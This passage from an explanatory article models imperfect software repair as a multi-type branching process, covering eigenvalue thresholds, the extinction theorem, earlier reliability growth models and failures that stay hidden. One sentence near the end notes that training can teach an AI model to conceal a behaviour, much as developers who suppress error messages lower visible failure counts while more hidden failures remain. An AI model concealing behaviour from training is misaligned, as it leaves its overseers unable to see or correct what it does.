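The second term makes up most of the backlog at first, and the total falls because that term is disappearing. By the fifth generation it has shrunk to about a quarter of one failure, which leaves only the growing term. For the 10 catastrophic failures in system B, the expected total is

73.8 × 0.537ⁿ − 63.8 × (−0.037)ⁿ

The terms nearly cancel at n = 0, so ten catastrophic failures will cause about as much repair work in later generations as 74 failures in system B's long-run mix. The jump to 42 occurs as this work becomes visible.

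Eigenvalues can be negative, as in system B, and with three or more types they can be complex. Neither kind makes sense as a growth factor, and an eigenvector with a negative entry makes no sense as a backlog. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that when a matrix has no negative entries, its spectral radius is itself an eigenvalue and has an eigenvector with no negative entries. Oskar Perron proved the theorem in 1907 for matrices whose entries are all positive, and Georg Frobenius extended it in 1912 to matrices that contain zeros.

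Frobenius's version requires the matrix to be *irreducible*, which means that every type can lead to every other type, possibly over several generations. Miermont (2018), in *Invariance principles for spatial multitype Galton-Watson trees*, states the result in the form needed for branching processes. For such a matrix, the spectral radius ρ is a positive, non-repeated eigenvalue, and the entries of its eigenvector are all non-zero and have the same sign. Dividing the entries by their sum gives the long-run proportions of each type, which are 84.1% minor and 15.9% catastrophic in system A, and 94.4% minor and 5.6% catastrophic in system B.

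A backlog approaches this mix if every other eigenvalue is smaller than ρ in absolute value. This requires some power of M to have no zeros, a property called *positive regularity*. An irreducible matrix can lack it. Suppose fixing a minor failure causes 0.5 catastrophic failures and nothing else, and fixing a catastrophic one causes 3 minor failures and nothing else. A backlog of 100 minor failures becomes 50 catastrophic, then 150 minor, then 75 catastrophic, then 225 minor. The count ratio alternates between 0.5 and 3 forever, while ρ is √1.5, or about 1.22. This is unlikely in real repair work, because some fixes fail and leave a failure of the same type behind. Such fixes put a non-zero entry on the diagonal of M, and one such entry is enough to make an irreducible matrix positively regular.

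The other eigenvalues determine how fast the mix of types settles. With two types, the backlog has a lasting part and a fading part, and each generation multiplies the ratio of fading to lasting by the smaller eigenvalue divided by ρ. This factor is about 0.29 in system A and about 0.07 in absolute value in system B, so the mix is nearly settled after four or five generations in A and after two in B.

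All this concerns expected numbers, but the proportions in a real chain can settle too. Athreya's *A Simple Proof of a Result of Kesten and Stigum* shows that if a supercritical process does not die out, its proportions converge in probability to the eigenvector. The proof assumes nothing about the offspring beyond finite means.

### What the count ratio measures

The sum of the entries in row i of M is the expected number of failures of all types that one type-i failure causes. The expected count ratio is therefore an average of the row sums, weighted by the current mix. In system A, if a share p of the failures is catastrophic, it is

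0.65 × (1 − p) + 3.9 × p = 0.65 + 3.25p

The count ratio exceeds 1 when p, the share of catastrophic failures, is above 10.8%. The original backlog had no catastrophic failures and the first generation had 7.7%, so the total fell in both of the first two steps. The second generation had 12.8%, and the total rose from then on. System B started with only catastrophic failures, which gave a count ratio of 4.2. The share then dropped to 4.8%, which lowered the ratio to 0.50.

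When the mix has settled, every type grows by the factor ρ, so the total does too and the count ratio equals ρ. It follows that ρ is also a weighted average of the row sums, with the long-run mix as the weights, and an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it:

smallest row sum ≤ ρ ≤ largest row sum

These bounds are sometimes enough to show whether repair ends, without computing ρ. The row sums of the earlier illustrative table with four types run from 0.11 to 0.90, so ρ must be below 1 and repair must end. Its value is about 0.37. The table's first-generation count ratio, 49.8/164 or 0.30, correctly indicated convergence but slightly overstated its speed. For systems A and B, the bounds are 0.65 to 3.9 and 0.32 to 4.2, so they don't show whether repair ends.

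The count ratio is therefore safe in two situations. The first is when the row sums are all below 1 or all above 1, because the ratio's expected value is then on the same side of 1 as the row sums, whatever the mix. It gives the right direction, though not necessarily the right speed. If the row sums are all equal, it also gives the right speed from the first generation. The second situation is a settled mix, which a team can check for by recording the types separately and waiting until their shares stop changing.

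If catastrophic failures are very rare at first, the backlog can shrink for a long time before it grows. Suppose fixing a minor failure causes 0.6 minor and 0.001 catastrophic ones, and fixing a catastrophic failure causes 3 minor and 1.1 catastrophic ones. Here ρ is about 1.106. A backlog of 10,000 minor failures shrinks for ten generations, to about 425, before it starts to grow. At the Linux chain's 97 days per generation, the team would see the backlog shrink for more than two and a half years. The team could see the problem much earlier by counting each type separately, because the expected number of catastrophic failures rises every generation, starting with 10, 17, 22 and 27 in the first four.

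Epidemiologists rely on the same settling of proportions. The early spread of a disease is close to a supercritical multi-type process in which the types are kinds of infected people. In *Agent based simulators for epidemic modelling*, Mittal, Juneja and Agrawal (2023) simulated Covid-19 in Mumbai using one million people, to avoid the computation needed to model all 12.8 million inhabitants. They took the course of the epidemic from day 21.5 onward, multiplied it by 12.8 and attached it to the original run at day 35. The result closely matched the full simulation. This works only if the infected population already has nearly the same composition on day 21.5 as on day 35. They also estimated the daily growth factor, 1.21, from deaths alone, which is valid once the proportions have settled because all types then grow at the same rate.

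The simulated epidemic had thousands of infections by then, whereas a generation of software failures may number only a few dozen, so few that chance alone moves the count ratio. In system A, if the numbers of new failures follow Poisson distributions (the standard model for counts of independent rare events), the second count ratio has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.16. A single measurement could easily be above 1, or low enough to look like rapid progress.

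### The extinction theorem

A few enormous chains can raise the average while most chains stop early, so a growing average does not settle whether a chain ends. The extinction theorem gives the condition for processes with finitely many types and an irreducible matrix, excluding the *singular* case, in which every fix causes exactly one new failure. In these processes, the chain of fixes and new failures ends with probability 1, from any starting backlog, if and only if ρ is at most 1. If ρ is above 1, a chain that starts from a single failure of any type has a positive probability of never ending.

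Morand attributes the theorem to 1948 work by Everett and Ulam and by Sevastyanov, and states it for positively regular matrices. Miermont assumes only irreducibility, so his version also covers the alternating example above. The standard accounts are T. E. Harris's 1963 book and Athreya and Ney's *Branching Processes* (1972), which credits Harris's book with extending the main one-type theorems to several types. Like the one-type theorem, this one assumes that fixes have independent results and that the offspring distributions stay the same, so a matrix that changes over time needs a different test.

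The restriction to finitely many types also matters. In *Extinction probabilities of branching processes with countably infinitely many types*, Hautphenne, Latouche and Nguyen (2012) give conditions under which a process with infinitely many types is certain to die out even though its expected size grows without limit, and they note that this is impossible with finitely many types.

The proof uses *generating functions*, which turn the offspring distribution of each type into a formula. Suppose that fixing a minor failure causes nothing with probability 0.4, one minor failure with probability 0.55, and one minor and one catastrophic failure with probability 0.05. These figures have the same averages as the first row of system A. The generating function is

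f₁(s₁, s₂) = 0.4 + 0.55s₁ + 0.05s₁s₂

f₁(s₁, s₂) is the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes, each multiplied by s₁ for every minor offspring and by s₂ for every catastrophic one. If s₁ is the probability that a chain starting from a minor failure ends, and s₂ is the same probability for a catastrophic failure, then f₁(s₁, s₂) is the probability that the chains of all the offspring end, because the probabilities of independent events multiply.

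Let qᵢ be the probability that a chain starting from one type-i failure ends. The chain ends exactly when the chains of all its offspring end, so

qᵢ = fᵢ(q₁, q₂, …) for every type i

One solution is always qᵢ = 1 for all types, but it may not be the only one. We can find q, the probabilities that the chain eventually ends, by starting with zeros and applying the functions repeatedly. The first application gives the probability that the chain has ended by generation 1, the second by generation 2, and so on. These probabilities never fall, and their limit is q. They also never exceed any non-negative solution, because the functions are increasing and the starting values are zero. So q is the smallest non-negative solution, just as the smaller root was the correct one for the surnames.

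It remains to connect q with ρ. Let xᵢ = 1 − qᵢ be the probability that a chain from a type-i failure never ends. For this to happen, the chain of at least one of its offspring must go on forever, and the probability of at least one such event is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. On average over the offspring this gives

xᵢ ≤ Mᵢ₁x₁ + Mᵢ₂x₂ + …

If any xᵢ is positive then all of them are, because in an irreducible process every type can lead to every other. In that case the inequality is strict for any type whose fix can cause two or more failures, since the sum counts twice the cases in which two of their chains survive. Now multiply the inequality for each type by that type's share vᵢ in the long-run mix and add them all up. Because vM = ρv, the right-hand side becomes ρ times the left:

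v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … < ρ(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …)

This is possible only if ρ is above 1. So if ρ is at most 1, every xᵢ must be zero and repair is certain to end. The remaining case is the one in which no fix ever causes more than one failure. Each chain is then a single line, and since the process is not singular, at least one type has a chance of stopping the line each time the line reaches it, so the line eventually stops.

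For the other direction, suppose that ρ is above 1. The matrix also has a *right eigenvector*, a column u of positive numbers for which Mu = ρu. Give each type i a trial probability εuᵢ of surviving forever, with ε tiny. Two offspring lines then rarely both survive, so applying the generating functions once changes the survival probability from εuᵢ to almost exactly ερuᵢ, which is larger. The probability of ending therefore falls below 1 − εuᵢ. The repeated applications that lead to q start at zero, which is below 1 − εuᵢ, and because the functions are increasing, the results never exceed it. Every qᵢ is therefore below 1.

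The theorem gives only the threshold, and the probability that a chain never ends depends on the full offspring distributions. If the numbers of new failures in system A are independent and follow Poisson distributions, solving the two equations gives a probability of 4.5% for a chain from one minor failure and 38% for a chain from one catastrophic failure. So most chains from a single minor failure stop, even though ρ is above 1. The probability that all the chains from the backlog of 100 minor failures stop is about 1%.

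At exactly ρ = 1, repair is certain to end but may take an extremely long time. Miermont shows that, if the offspring numbers have finite variance, the probability that a chain lasts at least n generations falls in proportion to 1/n, as it does with one type. The starting type affects only the constant factor, which is proportional to that type's entry in the right eigenvector. He describes irreducible processes as resembling, on a large scale, a one-type process with mean ρ.

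### Weighting failures by harm

The threshold stays at ρ = 1 even if a manager weights each type of failure by its harm, since one lost database matters more than a hundred misspelt labels. The weighted total can still follow a very different path from the plain count.

If a catastrophic failure counts as ten minor ones, the weighted totals in system A, starting from 100 minor failures, are 100, 110, 126, 146 and 170, without the misleading early decline. In system B, starting from 10 catastrophic failures, the weighted total falls from 100 to 60, 32 and 17, without the early jump. If a catastrophic failure instead counts as a thousand minor ones and system B starts with 100 minor failures, the weighted total rises from 100 to 2,030 because the first generation includes two catastrophic failures. It then falls to 1,017 and 549, and its growth factor approaches 0.537, as the plain count's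 does.

The reason is that, with weights of 1 and 1,000, the weighted total is always between one and 1,000 times the number of failures. The expected harm therefore shrinks to zero or grows without limit whenever the expected number of failures does. The same argument works for any positive, finite weights. It does not cover a catastrophe too severe for any finite weight to describe. For such a failure, the useful quantity is the probability that it occurs before repair ends.

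Weights can also sharpen the row-sum bounds. For each row of M, we multiply every entry by the weight of its column, add the products, and divide by the weight of the row's own type. The smallest and largest results again bound ρ. With a weight of ten for catastrophic failures, system A gives 0.6 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.1 for the first row and (3 + 0.9 × 10)/10 = 1.2 for the second, so ρ lies between 1.1 and 1.2. System B gives 0.5 and 0.6. The weighted bounds therefore show, without solving an equation, that ρ is above 1 for system A and below 1 for system B, which the plain row sums could not establish.

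A weight of ten works well because it is close to the ratio of the entries in the right eigenvector, which is about 11.3 in system A and 11.9 in system B. With exactly these weights, the expected weighted total is multiplied by ρ in every generation, including the first. A weight of 11.3 means that a catastrophic failure causes, on average, 11.3 times as many failures in distant generations as a minor one, regardless of how much damage either does.

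### When a type never leads back

A matrix is *reducible* if some type never leads to some other type, even after many generations. Probabilists then call the process decomposable, as in *Asymptotic behaviour of critical decomposable 2-type Galton-Watson processes with immigration* (2021). This can easily happen in a model of repair. For example, if nobody ever finds failures of a certain type, that type's row contains only zeros, so it never leads to any other type.

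To analyse such a matrix, we sort the types into groups, putting two types in the same group if each can lead to the other. The groups can be listed so that failures lead only to failures in their own group or in groups further down the list. *Viral Evolution and Adaptation as a Multivariate Branching Process* (Antoneli, Bosco and colleagues, 2011) sets out the theory in an appendix, following Kesten and Stigum. Each group has its own block of the matrix, and ρ for the whole matrix is the largest of the blocks' spectral radii.

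In one model of a virus, a particle of class r makes r copies of itself, and each copy drops to class r − 1 with probability d because of a harmful mutation. In the simplest version no mutation is beneficial, so no particle has descendants in a higher class. Each class is therefore a group by itself with the value r(1 − d), and ρ is the value for the highest class. If the best particles make four copies, ρ is 4(1 − d), and the virus is certain to die out once d reaches 0.75. Drugs that kill viruses by making them mutate faster work on this principle.

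In a reducible process, ρ above 1 no longer means that every type of failure can persist. Suppose, for illustration, that fixing a minor failure causes on average 1.1 minor failures and never a catastrophic one, while fixing a catastrophic failure causes 2 minor and 0.5 catastrophic ones. The catastrophic failures are certain to die out, but the minor ones may go on forever. In a second system, fixing a minor failure causes on average 0.5 minor and 0.1 catastrophic failures, while fixing a catastrophic one causes 1.1 catastrophic failures and never a minor one. Here the minor failures are certain to die out, but the catastrophic ones may go on forever. Both systems have a ρ of 1.1, but the long-run mix is entirely minor failures in the first and entirely catastrophic failures in the second.

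Convergence also depends on which types of failure are in the starting backlog. In the earlier example, fixing a misspelt label causes no new failures and fixing a timing error causes 1.2 more, so ρ is 1.2, but a backlog of only misspelt labels still clears in one generation. Hautphenne and colleagues give the general rule that a chain starting from a given type can last forever only if that type's group, or a group it can lead to, has a value above 1.

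Sevastyanov found an exception to the rule, which Antoneli and colleagues illustrate with two processes that have the same matrix. In both, type 1 individuals have only type 1 offspring, one on average. Each has none or two with equal probability in the first process, and always exactly one in the second. A type 2 individual always has two offspring, each of type 1 with probability d and otherwise of type 2. If d is at least one half, ρ is exactly 1 in both processes, but the first is certain to die out and the second never does. In repair, the second process corresponds to a defect that every fix moves to another part of the program. The matrix contains only averages, so it is the same for this defect as for one whose fix works half the time and causes two new failures the other half.

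Whether an entry in the matrix is zero or merely small can therefore determine whether a backlog is certain to clear. Suppose that fixing a minor failure causes 0.7 minor failures on average, and that fixing a catastrophic one causes 1.1 catastrophic failures. If fixes of minor failures never cause catastrophic ones, a backlog of minor failures is certain to clear. If one such fix in a thousand causes a catastrophic failure, the same backlog may lead to a chain of failures that never ends. Even in the second case, a maintenance log of a few hundred fixes would probably contain no catastrophic failure caused by fixing a minor one, so someone who filled in the matrix from the log would enter a zero.

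## Earlier software reliability models with several error types

Software engineers have modelled imperfect repair since the 1970s using *software reliability growth models*, several of which are special cases of the multi-type model. These models predict how failures become rarer as a team tests and corrects a program, usually to help decide when to release it. The papers use "faults" or "errors" for what the branching model counts as failures.

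### From pure removal to births and deaths

Gokhale, Marinos and Trivedi, in *Important Milestones in Software Reliability Modeling*, credit Jelinski and Moranda with the first model of this kind. It assumes that the software starts with a fixed number of faults, all equally likely to cause a failure, and that programmers remove each one instantly and without side effects. Its offspring matrix has a single entry, 0. Goel and Okumoto then allowed repairs to fail, so that each attempt removes the fault with probability p. The entry becomes 1 − p, and each original fault causes 1/p failures on average, which matches the one-type formula 1/(1 − m) with m = 1 − p.

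In neither model can a repair add a fault. Kremer (1983), in *Birth-Death and Bug Counting*, observed that many bug-counting models are death processes, in which the count can only fall, and replaced them with a birth–death process, in which it can also rise. Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2006), in *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models*, follow him in giving each repair three possible outcomes. The number of faults falls by one with probability p, stays the same with probability q, or rises by one with probability r. In the branching model these outcomes are 0, 1 and 2 offspring, because a fault that survives its repair counts as an offspring. The single entry of M is therefore

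q + 2r = 1 − p + r

Unless every repair leaves the count unchanged, the chain is certain to end when r is at most p. A team can therefore finish even if most of its repairs fail. For example, if p is 0.4 and q and r are both 0.3, each repair leaves a mean of 0.9 faults in place of the one it was meant to fix. If r is larger than p, a chain that starts from one fault ends with probability p/r, which is 0.8 when p = 0.4 and r = 0.5.

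Kremer's failure rate can vary with time. This changes how long the whole repair process takes but not whether it ends, as long as testing doesn't slow so much that some faults are never found. In *A Non-Homogeneous Markov Software Reliability Model with Imperfect Repair*, Gokhale, Philip and colleagues let one repair add several faults and let repairs take time, neither of which Kremer's model allows. They also let tests miss faults. In their examples, with 50 and 100 faults, a test that reaches a fault reveals it with probability 0.9.

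### Three types that do not mix

The most popular models assume that the number of failures found by time t follows a Poisson distribution. Its mean, the *mean value function*, is the expected cumulative number of failures, written here as μ(t). Hoang Pham added imperfect repair to this approach with two equations, in which a prime denotes a rate of change:

μ′(t) = b[a(t) − μ(t)]

a′(t) = βμ′(t)

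Here a(t) is the number of faults that the program had at the start plus those that repairs have added since. The detection rate b gives the chance per unit of time that testing finds any particular remaining fault, and β is the mean number of new faults per removal, so β is the single entry of M. If the program starts with a₀ faults, the solution is

μ(t) = a₀/(1 − β) × [1 − e^(−(1−β)bt)]

When β is below 1, the curve levels off at a₀/(1 − β), which is again the one-type formula.

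Pham also published a model with critical, major and minor errors. *Software reliability modelling with imperfect debugging and multiple error types* (Lynch, 1993), a thesis that Pham co-advised, describes a three-type model without "interaction", meaning that removing an error can introduce only errors of the same type. Pham's three-type model appears to have this form too. Each type then has its own copy of the two equations, with its own b and β, so M is diagonal with entries β₁, β₂ and β₃, and its spectral radius is the largest of the three. M is reducible, so one type can die out while another keeps growing.

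Critical errors in this family of models are also the hardest to detect, so their share of the remaining errors can grow as testing continues. For example, a program might start with 60 minor errors, with b = 0.1 per week and β = 0.1, and 5 critical ones, with b = 0.02 per week and β = 0.4. The expected number of each type remaining after t weeks is its starting number times e^(−(1−β)bt). After a year, about 0.6 minor and 2.7 critical errors remain. The total has fallen by 95%, and the critical share has risen from 8% to 83%.

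A single scale from minor, easily found errors to critical, hard-to-find ones cannot represent a catastrophic failure that everybody notices at once, or a trivial one that nobody finds. The zeros off the diagonal are a stronger restriction, because they mean that fixing an error of one type cannot introduce an error of another. A diagonal model therefore rules out the Debian change, in which silencing a harmless warning led to guessable keys.

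Kaushik and Kumar presented another diagonal model in 2015, with simple, complex and critical errors. It is a Markov model, meaning that the chance of each next step depends only on the current number of errors of each type. In their equations, errors multiply and disappear only within their own type. With the paper's default rates, a simple error adds others at a rate of 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 per unit of time, and programmers remove it at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so it has 0.6 offspring on average before they remove it. The same calculation gives 3 for complex errors and 0.15 for critical ones, so ρ is 3.

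Without a limit, complex errors would multiply at these rates, and a program with one complex error would eventually become free of errors with probability 1/3. The model, however, forbids the total number of errors from exceeding a limit N. A process with a ceiling and some chance of falling from every level must eventually reach zero, so the limit guarantees convergence regardless of the quality of the repairs. Convergence can be very slow, though. With N = 4, a program with a single complex error takes about 306 units of time on average to become free of errors, and with N = 10 it takes about 79,000. The paper's numerical results cover five units.

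### Fixes that cross between types

Lynch's second model has only two types but lets them interact, at the price of less manageable mathematics. Extending Pham's equations in the same way shows why. Let x₁ and x₂ be the expected numbers of remaining errors of each type, and let β₁₂ be the mean number of type-2 errors that the removal of a type-1 error adds. Then

x₁′ = −b₁(1 − β₁₁)x₁ + b₂β₂₁x₂

x₂′ = b₁β₁₂x₁ − b₂(1 − β₂₂)x₂

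Each equation now contains both unknowns, so nobody can solve one without the other. The convergence condition is still simple. Both numbers shrink to zero if β₁₁ and β₂₂ are below 1 and

b₁b₂[(1 − β₁₁)(1 − β₂₂) − β₁₂β₂₁] > 0

The detection rates are positive, so they cancel, leaving the two-type loop test for M. In models of this form, a hard-to-find error is one that testing finds late, but the probability d that somebody ever fixes it is always 1. Making an error harder to find delays the end of repair but does not change whether repair ends.

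*Modeling Software Relability with Multiple Failure types and Imperfect Debugging* (Moon, 1998) uses three interacting error types. Critical errors are again the hardest to detect and the most expensive to remove, and removing an error may introduce errors of any type. The curve of expected failures is S-shaped. If the type of error a repair introduces depends on the type it removes, M has nine separate entries and convergence depends on its spectral radius, ρ. Otherwise, all three rows are the same and ρ is the sum of one row.

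In *Software-reliability growth model* (1994), Zeephongsekul, Xia and Kumar classify errors by origin instead of severity. They call faults from the program's development primary. An imperfect repair of a primary fault leads to a secondary one, which causes a failure after a delay. If the repair of a primary fault is imperfect with probability c, and repairs of secondary faults never add faults, the only non-zero entry in M is c, in the row for primary faults and the column for secondary ones. Both eigenvalues are zero, and every chain ends by the second generation.

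This shortcut is accurate when few repairs go wrong. From 100 primary faults with c = 0.2, the model predicts 120 total failures, compared with 125 if secondary repairs are as risky as primary ones. With c = 0.8, the totals are 180 and 500. If secondary repairs could add secondary faults, the diagonal would have a second entry, s, and repair would end only if s were small enough. *On a software reliability growth model with error generation* (1995) also uses primary and secondary errors but lets the two kinds affect the detection rate differently.

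*Mixture models for reliability of software with imperfect debugging* (Fakhre-Zakeri and Slud, 1995) describes models in which detectability can change from parent to offspring. Each bug has its own randomly chosen rate of causing failures, and a failure can introduce a new bug with a different rate. The types are in effect a continuous range instead of a short list.

The next table shows the main models in terms of the offspring matrix M. Semicolons separate the rows of M, and the table entry for Zeephongsekul and colleagues assumes perfect secondary repairs.

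| Model | Types | How testing finds errors | M | Repair is certain to end if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | One | At a rate that can vary with time | 1 − p + r | r ≤ p |
| Pham's equations without interaction | Critical, major, minor | At a constant rate for each type | β₁, 0, 0; 0, β₂, 0; 0, 0, β₃ | No β exceeds 1 |
| Kaushik and Kumar | Simple, complex, critical | At a constant rate for each type | 0.6, 0, 0; 0, 3, 0; 0, 0, 0.15 | Always, because of the limit N |
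| Moon | Critical, major, minor | Critical errors with most difficulty | Up to nine non-zero entries | ρ ≤ 1 |
| Zeephongsekul and colleagues | Primary, secondary | Secondary errors after a delay | 0, c; 0, 0 | Always |

Recent work has refined the curves more than the links between fault types. Tiwari and Sharma give their four classes of fault a *change point*, when the rates of detection and correction shift, for instance because the testing strategy changes. Their summary mentions imperfect debugging but does not indicate that fixing a fault of one class can cause a fault of another. *Imperfect Debugging Software Reliability Model with Exponential and Linear Characteristics* (Liao, Chiang and Liao, 2025) adds two more models based on the Poisson process.

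### What a curve of expected failures cannot show

These papers provide little evidence about the size of the entries in M. Kaushik and Kumar chose their rates for illustration and fitted no data. Moon gives a numerical example, as do Zeephongsekul and colleagues. The latter estimate their parameters by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observations most probable. Tiwari and Sharma fit their parameters by least squares and judge the results by how closely the curves follow the data.

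Even a perfect fit may say nothing about offspring. Consider two programs that follow Pham's one-type equations. The first starts with 500 faults, testing finds each at a rate of 0.02 per week, and repairs never add any. The second starts with 100 faults, the rate is 0.1 per week, and each repair adds 0.8 new faults on average. Both have the same curve:

μ(t) = 500 × (1 − e^(−0.02t))

In a Poisson model, this curve determines the probabilities of all possible failure times, so no statistical method could distinguish the two programs using those times alone. Recording each failure's severity would not help, because in a diagonal model each type's curve has the same ambiguity. To measure β, a team has to find out which failures its fixes caused.

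The curve also gives the wrong answer when used to calculate the chance that no more failures will occur. Suppose the initial number of faults has a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and each repair adds 0.8 new faults on average. The expected total is then 5 failures. A Poisson model with that mean puts the chance of no failures at e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. In the branching process, no failures occur if there are no initial faults, which has probability e⁻¹, or 37%. The chance is higher because failures in the branching process come in families, each descending from one initial fault, rather than independently over time as in the Poisson model.

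At β = 1 the curve becomes a straight line, μ(t) = a₀bt, which suggests that repair never ends, even when the chain is certain to end.

Markov models avoid this mistake because they track the actual number of faults present. Kaushik and Kumar calculate the probability that the program is free of errors at time t, which in their model is the probability that repair has ended by then. Gokhale, Philip and colleagues propose stopping tests once the probability is high enough that programmers have fixed a given number of faults and have no repairs pending.

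Neither calculation gives the chance that a critical error appears before repair ends. One could calculate it from Kaushik and Kumar's model for a program that already contains critical errors. For a program that starts with only simple errors, the chance would be zero, because in the model's equations a simple error never leads to a critical one.

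## Hidden failures and what repair leaves behind

A hidden failure may be found late or never found. As in the growth models, late discovery delays the end of repair but does not change whether repair ends. A failure that is never found helps repair to end because it has no offspring, but it remains in the system afterwards.

### Failures found late

So far the model has counted generations, not months. The *age-dependent* process, defined in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bellman-Harris process*, adds time by giving each individual an independent random lifetime, at the end of which it produces its offspring. This suits repair, because the fix that removes a failure also causes its offspring. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) describes a more general version, the Crump–Mode–Jagers process, in which an individual can have offspring at several ages, as a failure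 might if maintainers released several partial patches for it.

In the long run the expected number of failures usually changes in proportion to e^(αt), where t is time and α is the *Malthusian parameter*. With one type of failure, α is the solution of

m × E[e^(−αL)] = 1

where L is the time from a failure's appearance to its fix. At α = 0 the left-hand side equals m, and it falls as α rises. So α is positive when m is above 1 and negative when m is below 1, however long the delays are. With several types, we multiply each row i of M by E[e^(−αLᵢ)] and look for the α that makes the spectral radius of the result equal to 1. At α = 0 that matrix is M itself, so the threshold stays at ρ = 1.

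Delays in finding and fixing failures can make the early records very misleading. Suppose that fixing a visible failure causes on average 0.5 visible and 0.4 hidden failures, and fixing a hidden one causes on average 1.0 visible and 0.6 hidden failures. Developers find and fix every visible failure after one month and every hidden failure after twelve. The table starts from 100 visible failures.

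| Month (illustrative) | New visible failures | Hidden failures in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 70 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 79 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 80 |
| 13 | 40 | 64 |
| 14 | 40 | 72 |
| 15 | 30 | 84 |

For a year, the number of new failures in the log halves every month until there are practically none. In month 13 the developers reach the hidden failures from their first round of fixes, and 40 visible failures appear at once. This second wave totals 160 visible failures, compared with 200 in the first wave including the original backlog, so the developers may still believe they are making progress. But the 80 hidden failures of the first wave have led to 112 hidden failures in the second, and each later wave is 1.4 times as large as the one before.

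The spectral radius in this example is about 1.184. If developers found the hidden failures within a month too, the expected number of failures would grow by 18% a month and double in about four months. With the twelve-month delay, it grows by 2.6% a month in the long run and doubles in 27 months.

Delay also slows a decline. If each fix of a hidden failure causes, on average, only 0.2 visible and 0.1 hidden failures, ρ is about 0.646. The expected number of failures then falls by 35% a month when developers find everything within a month, but by only about 10% a month when they take twelve months to find hidden failures.

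Mehri (2026), in *Extinction Time Estimate for Subcritical (Binary) Homogeneous Crump-Mode-Jagers Processes*, studies how long a large subcritical population takes to die out, assuming that a negative α exists. Such an α may not exist if some failures take extremely long to find. For example, if the chance that a failure is still undiscovered after t months falls only in proportion to 1/t², the average in the equation is infinite for every negative α. The number of failures still shrinks to zero, but more slowly than at any constant percentage rate. Discovery times in real software vary widely, as the Debian and Log4j cases showed.

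Whether people find a failure late or never depends on how long they use and maintain the system. If a firm retires a program after five years, nobody finds a failure that would have taken six years to find. In that case d is the probability that somebody finds and fixes a failure within five years.

### Failures that nobody finds

Now suppose each hidden failure has probability 1 − d of never being found, while developers still find and fix every visible one. Each fix has the same offspring as before.

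| M (illustrative): offspring per failure | New visible | New hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Hidden failure | 1.0 × d | 0.6 × d |

The eigenvalues are the roots of

λ² − (0.5 + 0.6d)λ − 0.1d = 0

If nobody finds any hidden failures, ρ is 0.5. It rises to about 0.858 when developers find half of them and to about 1.184 when they find them all. It passes 1 when d is about 0.714, so better detection can turn a repair process that is certain to end into one that may go on forever. Better detection can never lower ρ if the quality of the fixes stays the same, because every entry in the hidden row is proportional to d.

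But a low ρ can also mean that many failures are still in place. The *residual stock* is the number of failures that remain in the system, unfound, when repair has ended. To calculate its expected size in general, we first add up the failures of each type over all generations. For ρ below 1 the totals are

N = Z₀ + Z₀M + Z₀M² + … = Z₀(I − M)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. We then multiply the total for each hidden type by its value of 1 − d and add up the results.

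With one visible and one hidden type, a shorter calculation works and also shows when detection helps. In the example, fixing a hidden failure directly causes, on average, 0.6 new hidden failures and 1.0 visible failure. Together with its visible descendants, that visible failure makes 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 visible failures, and fixing those two causes another 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 hidden failures. Each hidden failure that developers fix therefore leads to k = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 new ones.

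A chain that starts from one visible failure produces 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 hidden failures before anyone finds any of them. Each of these leads on average to dk more, then (dk)² more, and so on, for a total of 0.8/(1 − dk). A share 1 − d of the total stays in the system, so for dk below 1

expected residual stock = 0.8 × (1 − d)/(1 − dk)

The stock of hidden failures falls as d rises if k is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. At k = 1, each hidden failure that developers remove is replaced by another, so the stock stays at 0.8 for any d below 1.

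The next table compares these fixes with cleaner ones, where each fix of a hidden failure causes 0.2 visible and 0.1 hidden failures. Fixes of visible failures are the same in both cases. With the cleaner fixes, k is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.26.

| d (illustrative) | ρ, k = 1.4 | Expected fixes | Residual stock | ρ, k = 0.26 | Expected fixes | Residual stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
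| 0.5 | 0.858 | 6 | 1.33 | 0.576 | 2.6 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 86 | 12 | 0.605 | 3.0 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.184 | infinite | – | 0.646 | 3.5 | 0 |

With the first kind of fix, developers who find half of the hidden failures (d = 0.5) do three times as much work as developers who find none, and leave 1.33 hidden failures behind instead of 0.8. At d = 1, a chain leaves no hidden failures if it ends, but a chain from one visible failure has about a 22% chance of going on forever if the numbers of offspring follow Poisson distributions. With the cleaner fixes, ρ also rises with d, but the number of hidden failures left behind falls to 0.46 at d = 0.5 and to zero at d = 1.

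If k is only slightly below 1, finding a moderate share of the hidden failures lowers the stock only a little. At k = 0.9, finding half of them lowers it from 0.8 to 0.73, and finding 90% lowers it to 0.42. Most of the reduction comes from finding the last few percent, which are probably the hardest to detect.

Judging repair by ρ alone can reward developers for hiding failures. Suppose nobody finds hidden failures, and each fix of a visible failure causes, on average, 0.5 visible and 0.4 hidden failures. Developers then start to suppress error messages, which changes these averages to 0.2 and 0.7. As a result, ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the expected number of fixes falls from 2 to 1.25, but the residual stock rises from 0.8 to 0.875. Training can have a similar effect on an AI model if it teaches the model to conceal a behaviour.

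In the earlier illustrative table with four types, ρ is only about 0.37. Starting from the same backlog of 164 failures, the maintainers make about 158 fixes over all generations. By the end, they have dealt with every catastrophic failure they could see, but hidden catastrophic failures have risen from 10 to 11 on average, and hidden minor failures from 50 to 56. About 15 visible minor failures also remain, which the maintainers have chosen not to fix.

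These results don't justify leaving hidden failures alone. The residual stock is a count of failures, not weighted by harm, and replacing one catastrophic failure with 1.4 minor ones is usually an improvement. Instead of making an ordinary fix, developers who find a failure can also switch off the feature, warn users or wait until they understand the code better. The model's d combines finding and fixing, but only fixing introduces new failures.

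### What the visible failures reveal

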